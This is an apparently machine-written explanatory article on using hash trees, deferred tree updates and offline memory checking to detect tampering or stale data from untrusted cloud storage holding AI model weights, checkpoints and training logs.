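# Can integrity checks on untrusted cloud storage protect AI model weights, checkpoints and training logs?

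## What cloud storage can do to weights, checkpoints and logs, and how hash trees detect it

Authenticated storage uses cryptography to let a customer detect when a storage provider returns altered or outdated data. The customer keeps one short value in a safe place and can check any piece of a much larger body of data against it. Researchers developed these methods mainly for databases and for the virtual disks that cloud companies attach to rented machines. AI developers now store model weights, checkpoints and training logs with the same companies. These files are far larger than database pages, and programs read and write them differently, so the guarantees and overhead established for databases may not carry over.

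All the methods start from a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short digest, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one bit of the input changes the digest, and for the functions in current use nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. A customer who uploads a file can keep its digest on their own machine, then recompute the digest after downloading the file and compare the two. This is enough for a single file that never changes and is always read in full. It works poorly for a disk from which a program reads a few kilobytes at a time, because each read would require hashing the whole disk.

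### Weights, checkpoints and training logs

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A developer writes them once, when training ends, and many machines then read them from beginning to end. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 1.56 terabytes of weights, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published six models with their training history in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which lists 758 gigabytes of weights for the largest model and 2.2 gigabytes for the smallest.

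A service that answers users' requests loads the same weights repeatedly, and each download gives a dishonest storage provider another opportunity to return different data. According to *FlashBoot* (2026), the service loads weights when the operator first deploys the model, brings it back after unloading it to free capacity, adds copies to meet rising demand, or replaces a failed machine. In the tests of *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a server that relied on object storage (a cloud service that keeps whole files under a name) downloaded a 140-gigabyte model at every start, which took about 40 minutes. A server on a machine that already held a copy was ready in under 12 seconds.

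A checkpoint is a saved state from which a training run can resume. It holds the weights, often at higher numerical precision than in the finished model, the optimizer state (running statistics the training algorithm keeps for the weights) and the run's position in the training data. This makes it several times larger than the finished model. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), an engineering study of one model's training, a resumable checkpoint takes 923 gigabytes and the weights for serving take about 225. Training software also splits a checkpoint into files that each hold part of the model or of the optimizer state, hundreds to thousands of them according to *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025).

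Checkpoints are written to storage in bursts. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) followed a cluster of 504 GPUs for 55 days and counted 523 bursts of writing, at up to 43 gigabytes per second across the cluster. Heavy reading came when a training session started. The engineers of the Apertus language model sent checkpoints to high-capacity hard disks because the writes are long and sequential, and kept flash storage for the small, scattered reads of training data (*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, 2026).

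Most checkpoints are never loaded. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps over the 450,000 steps of its largest model's pre-training, or some 1,800. It eventually deleted most of them, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps, and copied completed ones to Amazon S3, Amazon's object storage. When the loss (the measure of error that training drives down) suddenly jumped, the team usually resumed from the latest checkpoint, but in 40 cases it went further back, once by 4,217 steps. Near step 200,520, the run resumed from a single checkpoint more than forty times. The next stage of training began from an average of the last few checkpoints. An attacker who alters one checkpoint at random will therefore probably alter one that nobody needs, but an attacker who answers the read requests can see which checkpoint is being loaded and alter that one.

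A training log records which data a run used, its settings, the loss at each step, and which checkpoints it saved. A run only adds to its log, and the log is small. At a hundred bytes a step, the losses of a 450,000-step run take up 45 megabytes. The log also contains information that can't be recovered from the finished weights. In the first phase of the K2 Team's largest run, 69% of the loss-spike episodes occurred in stretches of training that the team later discarded.

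Both people and software read training logs. In *K2-Horizon*, a monitor checks the last 35 minutes of losses every half hour and rolls the run back to a checkpoint if ten consecutive losses exceed 0.97 and the largest of them exceeds 1.2. An attacker who changed the logged losses before the monitor read them could force needless restarts or hide a real failure.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, rent much of their hardware. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the company's stock-market prospectus that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gets its computing capacity mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The three suppliers are also its competitors, investors and customers. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that they could put their own computing needs first and learn about its business from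 the inside. Both risks show that a host's interests can differ from its tenant's, though neither is tampering. OpenAI will take 457 megawatts of capacity over six years from the cloud company TensorWave, according to Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. Such contracts are for computing power, but developers that rent processors tend to rent the storage beside them too, because checkpoints are usually kept close to the processors that write them.

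### What a dishonest provider can do

*On Scalable Integrity Checking for Secure Cloud Disks* (Burke, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who controls the storage or the hypervisor, the cloud operator's software that runs customers' virtual machines. The attacker could be the operator itself, a single malicious administrator, or another customer who has gained privileges that the operator never meant to grant.

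The simplest attack is to alter a block of data, for instance to change some of the weights. The attacker can also return one valid block in place of another. Two pieces of a checkpoint often have the same size and layout, so training software might load them in the wrong order without an error. The attacker can also drop data, either by acknowledging a write and then discarding it or by removing the last entries from a log. In a replay, the attacker returns an old, validly written block in place of the current one while the system runs. In a rollback, the attacker restores the whole storage state to an earlier valid version, usually after a crash or restart, when the customer's machine has lost its record of later changes. If several machines read the same data, the attacker can show them different versions, for example by sending the new weights to the machines that an auditor tests and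 last month's weights to the rest.

Authenticity and freshness distinguish these attacks. Returned data is authentic if an authorised party wrote it and fresh if it is the latest version written.

Ordinary encryption can secure authenticity. The customer computes a message authentication code (MAC) for each block and stores it beside the block. A MAC is a keyed digest that only a holder of the secret key can produce. AES-GCM, a widely used cipher mode, encrypts the block and produces the MAC together. The provider doesn't have the key, so if it alters a block, it can't produce a MAC that matches. If the customer also includes the block's position in the calculation, the MAC won't match when blocks are swapped either.

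An old block returned with its old MAC still passes the check, even after the customer has overwritten both, because the MAC depends only on the key, the block's position and its content. Burke and colleagues describe how, on an ordinary disk, this may cause a machine to run an outdated version of a program, or a replayed table of file permissions may open a file to a user who should have no access to it.

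*K2-Horizon* reports that the loss of its largest model climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4 around step 84,114. That branch ended at step 84,547 with the loss still too high, and the run resumed from step 82,001 and passed the same point without trouble. Because the run saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, it must have written one for step 84,250 twice, once during the failure and once while training normally. Both checkpoints are authentic, so a storage provider that had kept the bad one could return it in place of the good one, and a MAC over step number and content would not detect the swap.

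The K2 Team calls such returns to an older checkpoint rollbacks. Storage researchers use the same word for an attack in which the storage provider, rather than the customer, chooses to return old data. A check that accepted only the newest checkpoint would have blocked all 40 of the team's deliberate returns. The customer instead needs to check that the storage as a whole is current, meaning that the file for step 82,000, for example, is still whatever the run last wrote under that name.

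Stale data also occurs without an attacker. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a path inside a container (an isolated software environment) that appeared to lead to shared network storage but led to a temporary local copy. Engineers misled by such a path can end up training the wrong checkpoint, even though every byte of it is authentic.

A version number inside each MAC does not solve the problem by itself, because the customer must then remember the current number for every block. Remembering all the MACs instead is no easier. At 16 bytes each, the MACs for one tebibyte (TiB, 2^40 bytes) of data in blocks of 4 kibibytes (KiB, 1,024 bytes each) fill 4 gibibytes of memory, which the provider must not be able to alter. *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings* (Burke, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2025) rejects keeping them all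 in secure memory as infeasible. With a hash tree, the customer needs to protect only a single value.

### A hash tree on four blocks

In this example, a file has four blocks, B1 to B4. H is the hash function, and the vertical bar joins two values end to end.

```
                  R = H(h12 | h34)
                 /                \
      h12 = H(h1 | h2)        h34 = H(h3 | h4)
       /          \            /          \
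  h1 = H(B1)  h2 = H(B2)  h3 = H(B3)  h4 = H(B4)
```

R is the root hash. The customer keeps R and leaves everything else, blocks and digests alike, with the provider. (On an encrypted disk the bottom row holds each block's MAC in place of a plain digest. The rest is the same.)

**Verifying a block.** The customer asks for B3. The provider sends B3 along with h4 and h12, the digests beside the path from B3 to the top. The customer hashes B3 to get h3, hashes h3 with h4 to get h34, hashes h12 with h34, and compares the result with R. The customer doesn't need to download B1, B2 or B4. If the provider sends a false B3, h4 or h12, the result can match R only if the provider has found two different inputs with the same digest, which nobody knows how to do.

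To replace B3 with a new version, B3′, the customer first verifies the old block as above, which establishes that h4 and h12 are genuine. Without this step, a provider could supply a false h12, and the customer would use it to compute the new root. The customer then computes h3′ from B3′, h34′ from h3′ and h4, and R′ from h12 and h34′. It sends the new block and the new digests to the provider and replaces R with R′ in its own safe storage.

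When the customer asks for the block again, the provider replays the old B3 and sends h4 and h12 with it. The customer hashes the old B3 to get h3, then hashes h3 with h4 to get h34, and h12 with h34 to get R. R was the correct root an hour ago, but the customer now holds R′, so the comparison fails.

The check therefore depends on keeping R′ where the provider cannot replace it with R. Burke and colleagues keep R′ in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor shields from the cloud operator's software. To protect R′ across restarts, they seal it, which binds it to a counter that nobody can decrease.

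The table compares the hash tree with a plain MAC for each attack. "Caught" means that the customer's check fails when the customer reads the data.

| Attack | MAC on each block | Hash tree, root out of the provider's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Alter a block | caught | caught |
| Swap two blocks | caught if the MAC covers the position | caught |
| Discard a write and keep returning the old block | missed | caught |
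| Cut the latest entries off a log | missed | caught |
| Replay an old block | missed | caught |
| Roll everything back after a restart | missed | caught if the newest root survived the restart |
| Show different readers different versions | missed | caught if the readers share or compare roots |

One widely used hash tree is in dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel that checks a read-only disk block by block. Android phones use it for their system software. The manufacturer builds the tree once, along with the software, and the phone gets the root hash from a source it has already verified during startup. The kernel then checks each block as it reads it and reports an error if the hashes computed from that block up the tree do not match the root hash. Because the tree never changes within a release, an attacker has no older version of a single block to replay. An attacker might still install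 an entire older release, which has its own valid root hash, unless the phone also checks which release it should be running.

Model weights also have one writer and many readers and stay fixed after release. The freshness question for them is whether a server has loaded the right release. Checkpoints and logs are more like the changing disk in the worked example, because new data keeps arriving and changing the root hash.

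### From four blocks to a terabyte

Doubling the data adds only one level to the tree. One TiB split into 4 KiB blocks gives 2^28 (about 268 million) blocks and a tree of 28 levels. A customer who has cached no intermediate digests verifies one read by hashing the block and then 28 pairs of digests. With 32-byte digests, the whole tree occupies about 16 GiB.

Disks use blocks of 4 KiB because programs read and write disks in small pieces. A program that loads weights reads all of them, so larger blocks barely slow it down. With blocks of 4 mebibytes (MiB, 2^20 bytes), the same TiB has 2^18 (262,144) leaves and 18 levels, and the tree shrinks to 16 MiB. The drawback is that a program that needs only 4 KiB must fetch and hash a full 4 MiB, which would be too slow for a busy database.

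At this block size, the bottom row of digests for all of Kimi K3 takes up about 12 megabytes. Any server could hold that list in memory and check each block against it directly. A disk needs a tree when the list of digests is too long to protect, but this is little reason to build one for finished weights. It is a stronger reason for storage that changes constantly, where the customer would otherwise have to protect and update a long list at every write.

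### Secrecy, recovery and quality

Integrity checks don't keep data secret or restore lost data. A provider that can read the weights can copy them without changing a bit, and only encryption prevents this. When a check fails, the customer knows to stop, but then needs a good copy from somewhere else. *FlashNext-RL* describes writing full checkpoints to the training machine's own disk because a save there takes only about 70 seconds, and accepting that the checkpoint is lost if somebody replaces the machine. A root hash could not restore that checkpoint.

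A matching digest also doesn't prove that authorised data is correct. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a bug in training software that reused a piece of memory before the program had finished with it. The corrupted numbers could look ordinary, so the model could have been learning from wrong values even when the loss looked normal. A checkpoint saved at that moment would have passed every test described above, because the first digest would have been computed after the damage.

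Deliberate damage can also occur before the weights are stored. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines its title term as the absence of secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. It notes that an attacker who adds poisoned examples to the training data may leave no obvious trace in the finished model. The developer then stores the resulting weights in good faith, and the storage returns them unchanged.

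Researchers and engineers disagree about what a customer should check, and when. Burke and colleagues (2025) would verify every read before the program receives the data and delay only the tree updates that follow a write. Some large key-value stores, which are simple databases that look up items by key, let programs use data immediately and verify the reads later in batches, which is faster. Those who treat a model as a finished product would have its publisher sign a manifest, a list of the model's files with the digest of each, and have the user check the whole model before loading it. Banerjee and Aarne also want tamper-proof logs and auditable records of the training data, because a file can be stored intact and still come from a corrupted training run.

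## The case for checking every read and deferring only the writes

Burke and colleagues argue that a machine should check all data from untrusted storage before a program receives it. They would postpone only the hash-tree update that follows a write. Their 2025 system, PAC (partially asynchronous integrity checking), follows this rule and protects a virtual disk block by block.

Reads need immediate checks because a program acts on what it reads. If it reads a replayed table of file permissions and the check fails a second later, somebody may already have opened a file without permission. Written data comes from the program itself, so there is nothing to verify at that moment. The machine only has to record the new MAC for checking later reads, and it can hold that record in its own protected memory for a while before moving it into the tree. Burke and colleagues measured the window of vulnerability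 from late read checks and ruled such checks out for PAC, though they also suggested a variant in which a check could wait until the program acts on the outside world.

### Why an update costs more than a check

Without a cache, checking a block and updating it take the same number of hashes, one for each level of the tree. Caching recently used digests in protected memory makes checks much faster. The machine verifies each digest when it loads it, so a check can stop at the first cached digest on the path. An update can't stop early, because it changes every digest up to the root. Burke and colleagues report about 2 microseconds to verify a block and 25 to update one.

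Hashing accounts for most of the 25 microseconds. In their earlier paper on cloud disks, Burke and colleagues timed SHA-256, the usual hash function for such trees, on an Intel server processor with built-in support for it. Hashing one pair of digests took about 0.49 microseconds, and each level of the tree took about 0.93 microseconds including cache lookups and copying. The tree for a 1 TB disk has 28 levels, so each update takes about 26 microseconds.

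One write often covers several blocks. A 32 KiB write covers eight, and existing designs lock the whole tree during each update, so the eight updates run one after another. Together they take about 200 microseconds, while writing the data takes about 60. In the earlier paper's tests, a 4 TB disk with a balanced binary tree, the kind dm-verity uses, had 75% lower throughput than with encryption alone.

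Wide trees were the slowest design in the tests, even though they have fewer levels. With 64 children per node instead of two, a 1 GB disk needs three levels rather than 18, but the machine has to hash 2 KiB at each level instead of 64 bytes. Wide trees also used the cache less efficiently.

### Dynamic Merkle Trees

The baseline for PAC is the Dynamic Merkle Tree (DMT), which Burke and colleagues presented at the FAST storage conference in 2025. A DMT shortens the path for the blocks that programs use most.

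Suppose a program directs a fraction fᵢ of its accesses to block i, and that block lies dᵢ levels below the root. If no digests are cached, the average number of tree levels to recompute per access is

f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

In a balanced tree on four blocks, every block is two levels down, so the average depth per access is 2. If B1 receives 70% of the accesses and the other three blocks 10% each, a tree with B1 directly under the root, B2 two levels down, and B3 and B4 three levels down reduces the average to 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.5. Huffman coding, a data compression method that gives frequent symbols short codes, finds the tree with the lowest average depth. It requires the access frequencies in advance and assumes that each access is independent of earlier ones.

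A running machine doesn't have those frequencies, so a DMT rearranges itself as it goes. The technique comes from splay trees, search trees that move an item towards the root whenever a program uses it. Such a move changes only a few pointers in a search tree, but in a hash tree it changes which digests the machine hashes together, so the machine must first verify the neighbouring digests and then recompute everything up to the root. A DMT therefore allows a move on only 1% of accesses. Each node has a counter that rises when the node moves up and falls when it moves down. The counter determines how far the next move goes, so frequently used blocks climb quickly while the rest sink.

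When accesses were heavily skewed, DMTs delivered up to 2.2 times the throughput of balanced binary trees, and more than 85% of the throughput of the best possible tree built with the whole access sequence known in advance. The skewed tests drew accesses from a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 2.5, in which the most popular item receives about three quarters of the accesses. When accesses were uniform, DMTs were 6% slower than balanced binary trees, and balanced trees with four or eight children per node outperformed DMTs by 25%.

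Burke and colleagues defend the skewed pattern with a published trace of 1,000 disks at the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, where more than 98% of operations were writes and a few blocks received most of them. When they replayed one of those disks, scaled to 4 TB, DMTs were 1.3 times as fast as binary trees, well short of 2.2 times. In a simulated transaction-processing workload, a DMT wrote 255 MB/s, compared with 152 MB/s for the dm-verity design and 319 MB/s with neither encryption nor integrity checks.

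With a DMT, a program that writes to disk still has to wait while the machine recomputes the path. The earlier paper mentions that other systems avoid this wait by verifying lazily, in batches, but rejects that approach because it gives up freshness. PAC removes the wait for writes and leaves read checks unchanged.

### One block through PAC

Block B3 in the four-block tree has MAC m. The machine holds the root hash R in memory and has also sealed R.

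The program now writes a new version, B3′. PAC encrypts it and computes its MAC, m′. It then adds an entry for block 3 with the value m′ to a queue in protected memory and sends the encrypted block to the disk. The program can continue at once, while the root is still R.

Before PAC updates the tree, the program writes the block again, this time as B3″ with the MAC m″, which replaces m′ in the queue. A correct read can no longer return B3′, so the tree never needs to include m′, and PAC saves one tree update.

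Next the program reads block 3, and the provider replays the original B3 with its original MAC. A check against the tree alone would accept it, because the tree's root is still R, which commits to m. PAC checks the queue first, and the read fails because the queue's entry for block 3 is m″ and the replayed block's MAC is m. If the queue had no entry for block 3, PAC would check the block against the tree.

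In the background, PAC reads the entry from the queue, verifies the digests beside the path and computes the new root, R″. The entry has to stay in the queue until R″ is in place. Otherwise, neither the queue nor the tree would briefly hold the current MAC, and a replay would succeed in that gap.

Finally, the program requests a flush (fsync on Linux) to make everything written so far permanent. PAC blocks the call until the queue is empty and the machine has sealed R″.

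| Event | Queue entry for block 3 | Root in memory | Sealed root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | R | R |
| Program writes B3′ | m′ | R | R |
| Program writes B3″ | m″ | R | R |
| PAC updates the tree | none | R″ | R |
| Flush returns | none | R″ | R″ |

### The flush as the point of commitment

PAC can postpone tree updates without breaking programs because programs already cope with similar delays on ordinary disks. An operating system normally reports a write as complete while the data is still in memory or in the disk's own cache, where a power failure may erase it. A program that must not lose the data requests a flush and waits for it to finish. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) states more formally that, after a crash, a disk may hold any subset of the writes that no flush covered, as long as the subset respects their order where order matters.

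An attacker who crashes the machine and discards unflushed writes therefore produces a result the program must be ready for anyway. Chu and colleagues describe a program that allows ten guesses at a password and keeps the count on disk. If it flushes the new count before it answers, the attacker can't get an extra guess by crashing the machine, provided the storage system detects rollbacks, as PAC does. If it doesn't flush, the attacker can crash the machine after each guess, before the count reaches the disk, and keep guessing forever. PAC can't prevent this because the attacker never rolls anything back.

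*AtomicDisk* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an eviction attack on a protected file system. When its cache fills up, the file system writes changed blocks to the disk before any flush. An attacker, who unlike a power failure can choose the moment, copies the disk in this half-written state and restores the copy later. Tian and colleagues want all the writes before a flush to take effect together or not at all. The machine can meet this requirement by sealing the root hash only at flushes, because a half-written disk then matches no sealed root.

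### The two theorems

Under PAC's first theorem, any read made while the machine is running either returns the latest version written to that block or fails, so a program never sees altered or outdated data, even for a moment.

The proof has two cases. If the queue holds an entry for the block, that entry is the MAC of the latest write, because newer writes override older ones. The provider can't change the queue, which is in protected memory, and can't forge a MAC. If the queue holds no entry for the block, PAC has already applied all of the block's writes to the tree, and the root in memory commits to the latest MAC. The provider would have to find two inputs with the same digest to pass off an old block as current.

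The argument also requires the disk to finish writes to the same block in the order the machine queued them. Disks work on many requests at once and don't guarantee this. If B3″ reached the disk first and B3′ then overwrote it, an honest disk would fail the check. Chu and colleagues' system prevents this by holding back a write while another to the same block is unfinished.

*Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* (Giantsidi, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) lists PAC among systems whose reads "can (temporarily) see corrupt or stale data". This contradicts the first theorem, which looks right. The replay of B3 above happened while the tree was out of date, which is when a stale read would have to occur, and the queue exposed it. The same passage says that DMTs spread verification over distributed nodes, but a DMT runs on a single machine, so the paper's account of related work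 seems hasty here.

By the second theorem, when a flush returns, the sealed root commits to every write the program had completed before requesting it. An earlier state of the disk will then fail the check, even after a restart.

Every completed write adds an entry to the queue. An entry leaves only when PAC applies it to the tree or a newer write to the same block overrides it. Once the queue is empty, the root in memory therefore commits to the latest version of every block. The flush finishes only after the machine seals that root, so after a restart the machine can detect that R is an old root and that a disk matching only R is out of date.

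Both proofs assume that the attacker can't read or change the virtual machine's memory, which holds the key, the queue and the current root. They also assume that the hash function is collision-resistant (nobody can find two inputs with the same digest) and that nobody can forge a MAC. Denial of service is out of scope, so the provider can still delete the disk or never complete a flush. The second theorem therefore guarantees less than its name suggests. If the provider discards B3″ just after the flush returns, the customer will find out at the next read but won't get the block back.

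### After a crash

The remaining assumption is that PAC stops after a crash and doesn't try to recover. This assumption matters more in practice than the others, because machines crash even without an attacker.

Suppose the power fails after B3″ reaches the disk but before the flush. The machine restarts with the sealed root R, which commits to the original B3, so the check fails even though the provider was honest. A dishonest provider could have passed the check by restoring the whole disk to its state at the last flush. Neither outcome contradicts a theorem, because the program never received confirmation of the flush. But a customer who has only the sealed root can't tell a power failure from tampering, and the disk no longer verifies.

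Other designs avoid this while still checking every read. Giantsidi and colleagues modified ZFS, an open-source file system that writes each new version of a block to a different location, so the old version is still intact if the machine crashes halfway. ZFS also keeps a log of recent updates. The modified version, ShieldZFS, verifies everything it reads from the disk. At each flush, it extends a chain of hashes over the log and registers the newest hash with a trusted service. After a crash, it fetches that hash, checks the log against it and replays the updates. With 500 log blocks to replay, recovery took 0.66 seconds, compared with 0.52 for plain ZFS. Most workloads ran less than 10% slower than on plain ZFS.

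*MlsDisk* (2026) also avoids overwriting data in place and builds a whole virtual disk out of secure logs. It ran 7.3 to 21.1 times as fast as SGX-PFS, a protected file system with a conventional hash tree, in small synthetic tests and 1.4 to 3.6 times as fast on recorded workloads. Burke and colleagues show that deferring tree updates can make writes fast. MlsDisk's results suggest that arranging the data to need fewer slow updates can too.

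Chu and colleagues object that designs built on a root hash only detect a rollback and can't undo it. Their system copies every write to at least one other confidential virtual machine, and a flush waits until the copies have arrived. If the provider rolls back one disk, the machine restores it from another. If the provider attacks all the machines together, this system too can only detect the attack and stop.

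### What Burke and colleagues measured

The main test ran on a local 1 TB NVMe disk (a fast solid-state drive). Writes made up 99% of the operations, each operation covered 32 KiB, and access was highly skewed. Burke and colleagues measured about 500 MB/s for PAC and 200 MB/s for DMTs.

These figures fit the time hashing takes. At 500 MB/s, a 32 KiB write takes about 65 microseconds, close to the 60 microseconds the earlier paper gives for moving the data alone. At 200 MB/s, it takes about 165 microseconds, and most of the extra time is spent on the tree. PAC's advantage grew to as much as 5.5 times with 256 KiB operations. Each of those covers 64 blocks, so a design that updates the tree before confirming the write must finish 64 updates first.

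PAC brought no gain on read-heavy work. It checks reads at the same point as older designs, and those checks already added little overhead when the cache was warm.

The result probably depends heavily on the skewed access. At 500 MB/s, a program writes about 122,000 blocks a second. If each tree update takes 25 microseconds and updates run one at a time, PAC can complete only 40,000 a second. The queue would keep growing unless something removed about two thirds of the entries. Overriding most likely removes them, because a program that keeps writing to the same few blocks keeps replacing its own pending updates. A program that writes every block once would not benefit from overriding.

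PAC reached over 85% of the speed of encryption alone when there were at least 1,000 writes between flushes. Burke and colleagues simulated sealing in these tests with a 5-millisecond pause. Whether that is realistic depends on where the customer keeps the root. Giantsidi and colleagues measured 0.68 milliseconds to register a new value with their own service. They cite 2.5 milliseconds for an earlier service called Nimble and about 100 milliseconds for the hardware counters in Intel's SGX, an older technology for shielding programs.

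The interval between flushes matters as much as the time each one takes. When Chu and colleagues ran the PostgreSQL database on a standard benchmark, the database had to wait for roughly one disk operation in five to be made permanent before it could continue. The table gives the share of time a machine would spend sealing if each write took 65 microseconds. It leaves out the time to empty the queue and assumes that every flush needs its own seal.

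| Time to seal the root | Flush every 1,000 writes | Flush every 5 writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 ms (Giantsidi and colleagues' service) | 1% | 67% |
| 2.5 ms (Nimble) | 4% | 88% |
| 5 ms (PAC's simulated pause) | 7% | 94% |
| 100 ms (SGX counters) | 60% | over 99% |

The 5-millisecond pause is a cautious choice for a customer with a fast registration service, but it is far too short for one who depends on hardware counters. When flushes are frequent, sealing takes most of the time whichever method the customer uses, so deferring tree updates makes little difference.

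Complete systems show the same weakness, though their measured slowdowns are smaller than those in the table. On a simulated mail server that flushes constantly, ShieldZFS was 1.7 times slower than plain ZFS. When Giantsidi and colleagues turned off registration, the overhead dropped to 2.5%, so nearly all of the slowdown came from waiting for the service rather than hashing. Chu and colleagues' system lost 71% of its throughput on the same mail workload, because each flush waits for another machine to confirm its copy. On PostgreSQL it lost only 15%.

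PAC's evaluation tested a busy local disk on which a program repeatedly changed small pieces of data. It did not test model files, object storage or many writers. In *CVM-Store*, Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) classify model weights and checkpoints as data that a program writes once. They argue that updating a tree at every write is redundant for such files when the machine can compute a fixed tree as it writes them.

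Chrapek, Orenbach and colleagues (2025) report the nearest test on an AI workload in *Hazel*, a system for network-attached disks. Like PAC, Hazel confirms a write before updating the tree but still checks that every read is fresh. For each unfinished write, it keeps a short record in memory that survives a power failure. The record contains the block's location and the old and new values of a number that changes with every encryption. Hazel can use this record to restore the tree after a crash. Chrapek and colleagues report overheads as low as 1 to 2%, including on a machine-learning training job.

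Hazel's design lets several customer machines write to the same pool of disks, but the test setup had only one such machine and one storage server. Hazel also requires more trust than PAC. The tree is on the storage server, so the customer has to rely on shielded software running there and on hardware that attests to which software is running.

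## The case for checking reads later, in batches

Key-value stores that check operations in batches are meant to ensure that tampering can't stay hidden, which doesn't require a check before every use of the data. *FastVer* (Arasu, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank's table of accounts with millions of reads and updates a second. People have a strong financial motive to tamper with such a table, but the bank also needs it to be fast.

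A hash tree is slow for this workload because every update changes the root. Even updates to unrelated accounts have to run one after another, so adding processors doesn't help. Arasu and colleagues put the limit at tens of thousands of operations a second, even when the trusted code runs on the same server as the data.

### Offline memory checking

In 1991, Manuel Blum and colleagues called a checker online if it catches a wrong value as soon as the storage returns it, as a hash tree does. They also described an alternative, the offline checker, which reports only at the end of a sequence of operations whether any value was wrong.

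The offline checker needs no tree. It uses a counter as a clock, and the storage holds a time beside each value. The checker also keeps two running hashes, one of the write set (everything it has put into storage) and one of the read set (everything it has got back). Each entry in either set is an address, a value and a time.

1. At the start, the checker stores every cell with a time and adds each entry to the write set.
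2. To read a cell, it fetches the value and the time, makes sure that the time is not later than its own counter, and adds the entry to the read set. It then advances the counter, stores the same value again with the new time, and adds this new entry to the write set.
3. To write a cell, it does the same but stores the new value instead of the old one.
4. To close the batch, it fetches every cell once more and adds the entries to the read set. If the storage behaved correctly, the two sets are now equal.

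The sets would grow without limit, so the checker keeps only a hash of each. It needs a multiset hash, which depends on how often each entry occurs but not on the order of entries, because entries come back in a different order than they went out. The checker can add an entry to the hash without reprocessing the earlier ones.

Suppose the storage has three cells, A, B and C, holding 5, 7 and 9. The program writes 8 to B and then reads B. With honest storage, the batch goes as follows.

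| Step | Storage returns | Added to read set | Added to write set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | nothing | (A, 5, 1), (B, 7, 2), (C, 9, 3) |
| Write 8 to B | 7, time 2 | (B, 7, 2) | (B, 8, 4) |
| Read B | 8, time 4 | (B, 8, 4) | (B, 8, 5) |
| Final scan | the current cells | (A, 5, 1), (B, 8, 5), (C, 9, 3) | nothing |

Each set ends up with the same five entries, so the hashes match.

Now suppose the provider replays the old value when the program reads B.

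| Step | Storage returns | Added to read set | Added to write set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | nothing | (A, 5, 1), (B, 7, 2), (C, 9, 3) |
| Write 8 to B | 7, time 2 | (B, 7, 2) | (B, 8, 4) |
| Read B | 7, time 2 (replayed) | (B, 7, 2) | (B, 7, 5) |
| Final scan | A and C correctly, B as the provider likes | (A, 5, 1), one entry for B, (C, 9, 3) | nothing |

The program receives the 7 and continues, detecting nothing wrong until the scan. By then the write set has two entries for B that the read set lacks, (B, 8, 4) and (B, 7, 5). The scan adds only one entry for B to the read set, so the provider can't supply both, and the hashes differ.

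Without the times, this replay would succeed. The write set would contain the values 7, 8 and 7 for B. The read set would contain 7 and 7, and the provider could make it match the write set by returning 8 in the final scan.

The checker must also reject any time later than its counter. Otherwise, a provider that could predict a future write might return its value early, with the time that write would receive. The entry would then be in the read set before it was in the write set, but the two sets would still match at the end.

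With both precautions, a match proves that every read was correct. Each entry in the write set has its own combination of address and time, so a match means that the provider returned each entry exactly once. The counter ensures that the provider returned no entry before the checker wrote it. At any moment, each cell has only one entry that the checker has written but not yet received back, and this is the latest one, so every read must have returned the latest value.

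### Security against a deliberate attacker

*Offline Integrity Checking of Untrusted Storage* (Clarke, Gassend and colleagues, 2002) adapted the method to storage that an attacker controls. According to the paper, the hash functions in the 1991 version detect random errors but are not cryptographically secure.

In *How Efficient can Memory Checking be?*, Dwork, Naor and colleagues instead describe the 1991 checker as secure without any cryptographic assumption. The two descriptions may rest on different models of the attacker. Dwork and colleagues assume the checker's small memory is secret, so the attacker never learns which hash function the checker chose.

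The faster of the two hashes that Clarke and colleagues propose works like a MAC for a collection. The checker applies a function F with a secret key to each entry and combines the results with XOR (⊕), which compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they differ. It also counts the entries. For the entries e₁ to eₙ, the hash consists of

F(e₁) ⊕ F(e₂) ⊕ … ⊕ F(eₙ) and the number n

The order of the entries doesn't affect the hash, and adding an entry takes one call to F and one XOR. The full version also mixes in a random number, which the checker can leave out if nobody else sees its hashes.

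An entry that occurs twice cancels itself out under XOR. The count distinguishes {x, x, y} from {y}, but {x, x} and {z, z} still have the same hash. This doesn't matter for offline checking, because the write set never contains the same entry twice. Clarke and colleagues prove that it is computationally infeasible for anyone without the key to find a set without repetitions and a different collection with the same hash.

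They tested the method on a simulated processor that checks its own main memory, using nine standard benchmark programs. Not counting the final scan, offline checking slowed the programs by 15% at worst and often by less than 5%. A hash tree slowed them by more than 50% at worst and typically by 10 to 20%. The tree was slower because its digests took up cache space that the programs needed, and fetching them used memory bandwidth. The times stored for offline checking took up one sixteenth of memory, compared with about a quarter for the digests of a similar tree.

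Offline checking can be slower than the tree for programs that need frequent checks, because each check ends with a scan of memory. One benchmark used 191 MB of memory, and each scan took about 140 million processor cycles. With a small cache, offline checking was faster than the tree only if the program made at least 5 million memory accesses between scans. For a program that used 2 MB, the threshold was about 100,000 accesses.

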